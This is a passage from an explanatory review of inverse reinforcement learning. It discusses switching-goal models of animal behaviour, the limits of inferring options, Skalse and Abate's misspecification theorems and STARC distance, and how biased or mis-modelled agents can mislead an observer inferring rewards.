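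*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models a mouse's reward in a maze as a mixture of several maps, with weights that change smoothly over time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the mouse has one goal at a time and switches abruptly. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, alternates between estimating how likely each action is to belong to each goal and fitting a reward function to each goal's share of the actions.

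The "Q-learning" in the method's name refers to how the observer solves for the rewards. Zhu and colleagues model the mouse as Boltzmann-rational, with nothing left to learn about its current goal, and don't assume that it uses Q-learning itself. For the maze, they used a variant that calculates the rewards from the known layout without Q-learning.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 trajectories from thirsty mice and 207 from mice with free access to water. The switching model predicted held-out behaviour better in both groups. Two goals per group scored best on a measure that penalises extra parameters. They named these goals "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice, and "exploring" and "tired" for the others. They conclude that a step function probably describes changes in the animals' goals better than a smooth one.

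The comparison doesn't isolate that question, though. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method predicted better than dynamic IRL even when each had only one goal, so some of its advantage comes from the way it solves for rewards. The simulated agent was also designed to switch goals abruptly. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), two of whom worked on the smooth model, provide better evidence in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They report that the rewards inferred by the smooth model had changed in abrupt steps. They fitted a switching model to each of the ten thirsty mice separately and found that about three goals were enough. The mice typically spent less than half their time seeking water and the rest exploring. Zhu and colleagues may have missed exploration in the thirsty group because they used trajectories that the earlier team had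 clustered and aligned to reduce variability.

Even if behaviour switches abruptly, it may be switching between routines instead of goals. When the reward can take any value for each state and action, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational under some reward function. A routine for running to the entrance therefore looks the same as a desire to be there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each action has only one possible result, a basic switching-goal model reduces to a standard method for dividing behaviour into segments, which contains no rewards. Zhu and colleagues' model of the maze meets this condition, so accurate predictions are evidence for the segments but not for the goals.

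The same difficulty arises in Zhu and colleagues' other experiment, where nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at any time. Here they did use Q-learning to solve for the rewards, and their model predicted choices better than a model that treated the mouse itself as a forgetful Q-learner. One of the three inferred "intentions" was to switch spouts on every trial, whether or not the last one had given water. Zhu and colleagues call this exploration, but it could equally be a routine of alternating. In the maze, an experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by moving the water and letting the mouse learn the new location. The mouse should then run there if it wants water, or to the old location if it is following its old routine.

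Both accounts also assume that the animal does one thing at a time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) instead describes behaviour as a changing blend of reusable patterns, so a mouse grooming its side might combine a grooming pattern with a turning one. The best description may depend on the task. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice catching crickets switched among a few objectives. It also tracks how the rewards of mice changed as they learned a labyrinth.

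### When the options are unknown

An observer who can invent options freely can explain any behaviour with any reward, just as when the planner is unrestricted. For example, the observer could give the commuter nine more routines that follow the same six blocks and differ only in what she would do if a road were closed. Because the Boltzmann formula assigns each routine its own share of the probability, the chance that she drives the usual way rises to 55% if she is indifferent to the view and 96% if she likes it. The drive is then only 1.7 times as likely if she likes the view as if she is indifferent. With a thousand such routines, the drive would be almost certain under either reward, and the observer would learn almost nothing from it.

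The observer therefore has to restrict which options it considers. Cundy and Filan's taxi has 500 states and six actions, which allows about 10^389 fixed policies, even before counting where each option could start and end. They assumed that the driver had at most three options, each of which took the shortest path to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. This leaves 697 possible sets of options. An observer that averaged over these sets and was given the correct β assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward, compared with less than 0.03 for the step-by-step observer.

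The restriction worked because the simulated driver's routines were on the list. If a real driver routinely wandered on the way to a landmark, this observer would have to explain the wandering as a preference or as noise. Longer lists also take more computation to search. If options lead to each of five landmarks from four different states, up to 1,024 option sequences may fit one trajectory, and that number grows exponentially with the number of landmarks. Cundy and Filan say that their method could not infer the 150 options used for Wikispeedia.

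Models in which an agent switches between goals need a similar limit, in this case on the number of goals, and predictive accuracy may not provide one. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a small neural network to predict the mouse's current goal from its path so far. They call this "inverse option discovery" because it looks for the rewards behind an animal's routines. With three goals, the model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, against 48% for Ke and colleagues' model. Accuracy on held-out data kept improving as goals were added, from 42% with one to 59% with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains were slowing and the task had two obvious goals, water and home, with exploration as the third. When they applied the method to people operating a robot arm, using five or more goals divided the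 behaviour into segments so short that some represented brief gripper adjustments.

The observer must also consider how the agent acquired its routines. Cundy and Filan's prior treats the agent's options as independent of the reward, but people often learn a routine because it once gave them something they wanted. Suppose people who like the harbour view are three times as likely to have learned the harbour route. Then the fact that the commuter has this routine is itself evidence that she likes the view, and one drive along the route favours that conclusion by about 20 to 1 instead of 6.6 to 1. If she learned the route when roadworks closed the main road, having the routine is no evidence that she likes the view, and the lower figure is right.

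## How wrong the assumed algorithm may be

No behavioural model of a person is exactly right, so an observer needs to know which errors will make the inferred reward wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the most common models are robust to when the observer has unlimited data. They extended the analysis in a longer 2024 article on partial identifiability.

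### When one model can stand in for another

Let f be the behavioural model the observer assumes, and g the planner the agent uses. Each maps a reward function to a policy. The observer sees the policy that g produces from the agent's true reward, and looks for a reward function from which f would produce the same policy.

The observer also needs a standard for when the inferred reward is good enough. Skalse and Abate use two. The looser one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Given one of these standards, f is robust to misspecification with g if:

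1. whenever f(R1) = g(R2), the rewards R1 and R2 are equivalent by that standard
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce
3. whenever f(R1) = f(R2), R1 and R2 are equivalent by that standard
4. f and g differ for at least one reward function.

Condition 1 is the most important, because it means that any reward the observer might infer is good enough. Condition 2 ensures that the observer never meets behaviour that its model rules out. Condition 3 requires the observer to succeed when its model is right. Without it, f could meet the definition only because the agent happened never to behave in ways that the observer can't interpret using f. Condition 4 just ensures that there is an error to tolerate.

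Suppose an observer infers rewards from film choices, assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and fixing the reward for horror at 0. The observer watches two agents with the same true rewards. One is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. The other picks its favourite genre 80% of the time and each of the other two 10%.

| | Thrillers | Comedies | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
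| Choices of the agent with β = 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Reward inferred from them | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Choices of the 80% agent | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Reward inferred from them | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

The observer infers rewards twice as large as the first agent's true rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It identifies the second agent's favourite, but wrongly concludes that this agent likes comedies no more than horror. The assumed model is therefore robust to the 80% agent by the looser standard but not by the stricter one.

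### What the three standard models tolerate

By the looser standard, an observer can safely assume Boltzmann choice for any agent that takes every action sometimes and takes optimal actions more often than any others. It doesn't matter how the agent chooses among the suboptimal actions. An agent that mostly picks its worst option, like the anti-greedy planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, doesn't meet these conditions.

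By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, and the true β may vary with the reward function but not with the state. Suppose the park is better than the street by 2 on dry evenings and worse by 2 on wet ones, and half of all evenings are wet. The walker chooses with β = 1 when it is dry and β = 2 when it is wet, because she takes more care to avoid getting soaked. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers that the park is better by 2 on dry evenings and worse by 4 on wet ones. The observer still identifies the best route for each kind of weather, but wrongly concludes that always taking the street is better than always taking the park, when the two are equally good.

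An observer who models the agent as optimal can't tolerate any error in that model. The model fails the stricter standard even when it is right, because optimal behaviour doesn't reveal how the agent ranks the worse policies. It can meet the looser standard, but only if it is exactly right. If the agent takes each optimal action some of the time, each behaviour the model allows corresponds to exactly one set of optimal policies. An agent that departs from the model must therefore either do something the model rules out or do what would be optimal under a reward with different optimal policies.

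This result rules out a guarantee of success, but it doesn't imply that the observer will usually fail. In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an exact planner that ignored the agents' biases still inferred useful rewards when the agents' choices had no noise.

In the third standard model, maximal causal entropy, the agent gets a bonus of α times the entropy of its choices. Jacq and colleagues' learners behave this way once they have finished improving. Skalse and Abate suggest that people might too, giving the example of someone who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would delay them. The model tolerates only a wrong α by the stricter standard and more kinds of error by the looser one. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of these further errors, but they place the model somewhere between the other two.

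The Boltzmann and entropy models aren't always interchangeable. Suppose the park route is worse than the street by 0.5, but the park contains a fork with two equally good paths. With α = 1 and no discounting, the fork adds an entropy bonus of 0.69, so an entropy-maximising walker takes the park on 55% of evenings. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice wrongly concludes that the park is better.

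None of these results depends on how the agent computes its policy, because the definition compares only the policies that f and g produce. An agent that plans and one that acts from habit count as the same if they would behave alike under every reward function. For the same reason, Skalse and Abate expect their results to hold for many models that nobody has formulated yet. If a model's policy changes smoothly with the reward but ignores the reward's scale, shrinking any reward towards zero leaves the policy unchanged, so every reward must produce the same policy as a reward of zero. A useful smooth model must therefore respond to scale for at least some rewards. An error in a parameter like β does no harm if it only rescales the inferred reward, because scale doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

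### A learner mistaken for a planner

The same test shows when an observer can treat a model-free agent as a Boltzmann planner. Suppose the walker stores a value for each route, starting at 0, and moves it a tenth of the way towards the route's reward each time she takes that route. She chooses a route by applying the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to the stored values. The reward is −8 for the park route and −10 for the street, as in the original walk home. Roadworks close the street for her first ten evenings, and she takes the street on the next five.

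| Evenings by park and by street | Stored value, park | Stored value, street | Chance of taking the park | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | −5.2 | −4.1 | 25% | Street better by 1.1 |
| 25 and 20 | −7.4 | −8.8 | 80% | Park better by 1.4 |
| 80 and 60 | −8.0 | −10.0 | 88% | Park better by 2.0 |

After 15 evenings the model fails by either standard, because the walker takes the worse route more often. After 45 evenings the observer is right about this walker, but the definition requires the observer to be right for every reward function. A walker with the same history would still favour the street if the street were worse than the park by less than about 6%. Once the values have converged, the walker is a Boltzmann planner and the model is correct.

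The failure comes from her uneven experience of the routes, not from learning itself. If she had taken each route five times, both stored values would be 41% of the true values. She would then behave exactly like a Boltzmann planner with β = 0.41, a difference the observer can tolerate even by the stricter standard.

Convergence doesn't help with every kind of learner. The stored values of Giles and Chan's Q-learners, for instance, converge to values that account for the agent's own future mistakes, so the agent may avoid the best route if that route is easy to get wrong. When the environment changes, such as when a gate is locked, even a converged agent's stored values are out of date again.

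### How far apart two reward functions are

Both standards treat a reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not, so a tiny error counts as much as a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the size of the error. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure of it. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves the list far from the original without changing the ranking of policies, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but favour opposite actions.

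Their measure, a STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"), removes the differences that don't matter before it compares anything:

1. Two kinds of change to a reward never affect the ranking of policies in a given environment. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average the same. Among all the versions of a reward that differ only in these ways, take the one with the smallest total size (the square root of the sum of squares).
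2. Divide it by its size, which removes the scale.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the film example, the first step just subtracts the average, which turns the true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 into 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The second step scales these to 0.71, 0 and −0.71. After both steps, the rewards inferred from the 80% agent are 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41, so their distance from the true rewards is 0.26. The distance for the agent with β = 2 is 0.

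If the distance between two rewards is small, an assistant that uses one in place of the other is guaranteed to lose only a small share of the most it could lose. A large distance guarantees that some choice between policies would lose a lot. Any other measure with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards, which is a large error. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but by their own formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

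With this measure, they showed exactly which departures from Boltzmann choice an observer who assumes it can tolerate, if the inferred reward may be off by at most ε. The agent must always behave like a Boltzmann planner whose reward is within ε of the agent's own. This condition covers every possible bias, but it is hard to check for any particular one.

### A slightly wrong discount rate or environment

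In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes the wrong discount rate can't be sure of finding the right optimal policies. Their 2024 paper shows that even a nearly correct rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, although they had earlier written that it "presumably" would. For any error in the rate, however small, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.

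Suppose the walker discounts by 0.9 per leg of the route and the observer assumes 0.89. The street is worth −10 to her and the park route −6 − 1.8 = −7.8. The observer sees from her choices that the park leads by 2.2, and accepts any reward that gives this lead at its own rate. Two of them are:

| | Modest reward | Extreme reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction to home, by the street | −10 | −10 |
| Junction to park | −6 | 882.2 |
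| Park to home | −2.02 | −1,000 |
| Park route at the observer's rate | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Park route at the walker's rate | −7.82 | −17.8 |

An observer who inferred the extreme reward and then planned for her using her real rate would send her down the street. If the error in the observer's assumed rate were halved, rewards about twice as large would lead to the same mistake. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it applies to every error, however small.

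A wrong model of the environment has a similar effect. In Skalse and Abate's example, the agent lives in a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take it right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each result. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. The agent behaves identically under both, but in a grid without slipping it would move in opposite directions under the two. If the agent slipped only 1% of the time, the diagonal moves would have to be worth 199 to keep the average at 1. The observer may have misjudged the environment, or the agent may have, as with the cyclist who was wrong about the drawbridge.

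These are worst cases, and one pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. In the walk-home example, an observer who knew that no leg was worth more than 30 in either direction could misjudge the park's lead by at most 0.3, and would still recommend the right route. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could help, but the observer must be sure the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

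The two errors also cancel if the observer plans with the same wrong rate in the same environment. The observer then recommends the park under either reward in the table. More generally, an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will recommend whatever the agent does most often in each state, which is right if the agent is Boltzmann-rational. But the observer could have made the same recommendation by counting actions. The errors matter when the observer uses the reward for something new, which is the main reason to infer one.

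Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging by this measure. If an agent with β = 1 picks A over B 50.1% of the time, A is better by 0.004. An observer who estimates 49.9% infers the opposite preference, and the inferred reward is at a distance of 1 from the true one. This error matters little in practice, because the agent is nearly indifferent between A and B. Skalse and Abate also prove that excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can be almost all shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

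The reassuring result about Boltzmann choice still holds, but it assumes that the observer knows the discount rate and the environment, and needs only the best policy in that environment.

### Biased agents in simulation

The theorems don't cover how well an observer does on average or with limited data. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality, each of which changes one part of the Bellman equation. An optimistic agent, for instance, exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one discounts the future too heavily. The agents acted in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and the observer chose among 64 reward functions after seeing up to 30 steps.

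When the observer knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds of irrational agent could reveal more about their reward than a rational agent did. The exception was an agent that perceived gains and losses unevenly. As with Giles and Chan's learners, a mistake can depend on the reward even when the correct action doesn't. In Chan and colleagues' example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether she prefers high or low speeds, so her behaviour reveals nothing about this preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't.

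This comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. The name "illusion of control" is also misleading, because that bias worked best at a setting where the agent treats a 90% chance as about 55% and so underestimates its control. The experiment shows that some biases can help inference, but not that typical human biases do.

When the observer instead treated a biased agent as rational apart from noise, the result could be worse than making no inference at all. The researchers scored the observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. If all 64 rewards start out equally likely, the score is 4.2 before any observation, and it rises to 6.9 if the agent's behaviour misleads the observer into giving the true reward a probability of 0.1%. Observers who assumed the right kind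 of bias but the wrong strength still did better than those who assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for anyone who can identify a person's main bias but not measure its strength, although Skalse and Abate's theorems don't guarantee it.

Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Inferring it would require a behavioural model, and any error in that model would carry over into the test.

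Researchers can avoid this problem when the agent is a program that they trained themselves, because they know its true reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tests IRL on language models in this way. The researchers take equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, split each into a prompt and a continuation, and train a reward model that scores toxicity. They fine-tune a language model with this reward, apply IRL to the result, and compare the inferred reward with the one they used. A language model also has tendencies from its earlier training on text, and fine-tuning may stop well short of the optimum. An observer who assumes that everything the model writes serves the toxicity reward will mistake some of these tendencies for preferences. Comparing the two rewards can reveal such errors, which a test on people could not.

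### Good predictions from the wrong reward

An observer who cannot see the true reward might judge a behavioural model by how well it predicts. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this can favour the wrong model. Their example is a person who works at a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. Suppose one model assumes that the person enjoys the task, and each day gives a 99% probability to their continuing it. It predicts the first 99 days well but gives only a 1% probability to what happens on day 100. A second model has the correct goal but assumes too much noise, and gives each of the 100 actions a probability of 94%. The data are 1.8 times as likely under the first model. The longer someone works towards a goal, the more the right model's small daily errors add up, and they can outweigh the wrong model's single large error.

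Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than this. Someone studying for an exam reads different things from someone reading for pleasure, so a model with the correct goal should also predict everyday behaviour better. They reply that similar expectations have failed before. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but for a long time the models that best predicted the next word ignored trees and used only the preceding words. They suggest that observers concentrate on the few predictions that depend most on the reward, such as what the person does on day 100.

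The data may leave out the outcome a person was working toward. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies have long records of what people do online, such as a student reading course notes, but seldom have records of the exam or job she was reading for. An observer with only the online records could predict her browsing very well and still conclude that she reads course notes because she likes them.

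A behavioural model can also be wrong about what counts as a choice. If a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, software that labels actions in video may record the blow as a choice. If someone keeps resetting their password because they forget it, an observer whose model doesn't account for forgetting may infer that they want to keep resetting it.
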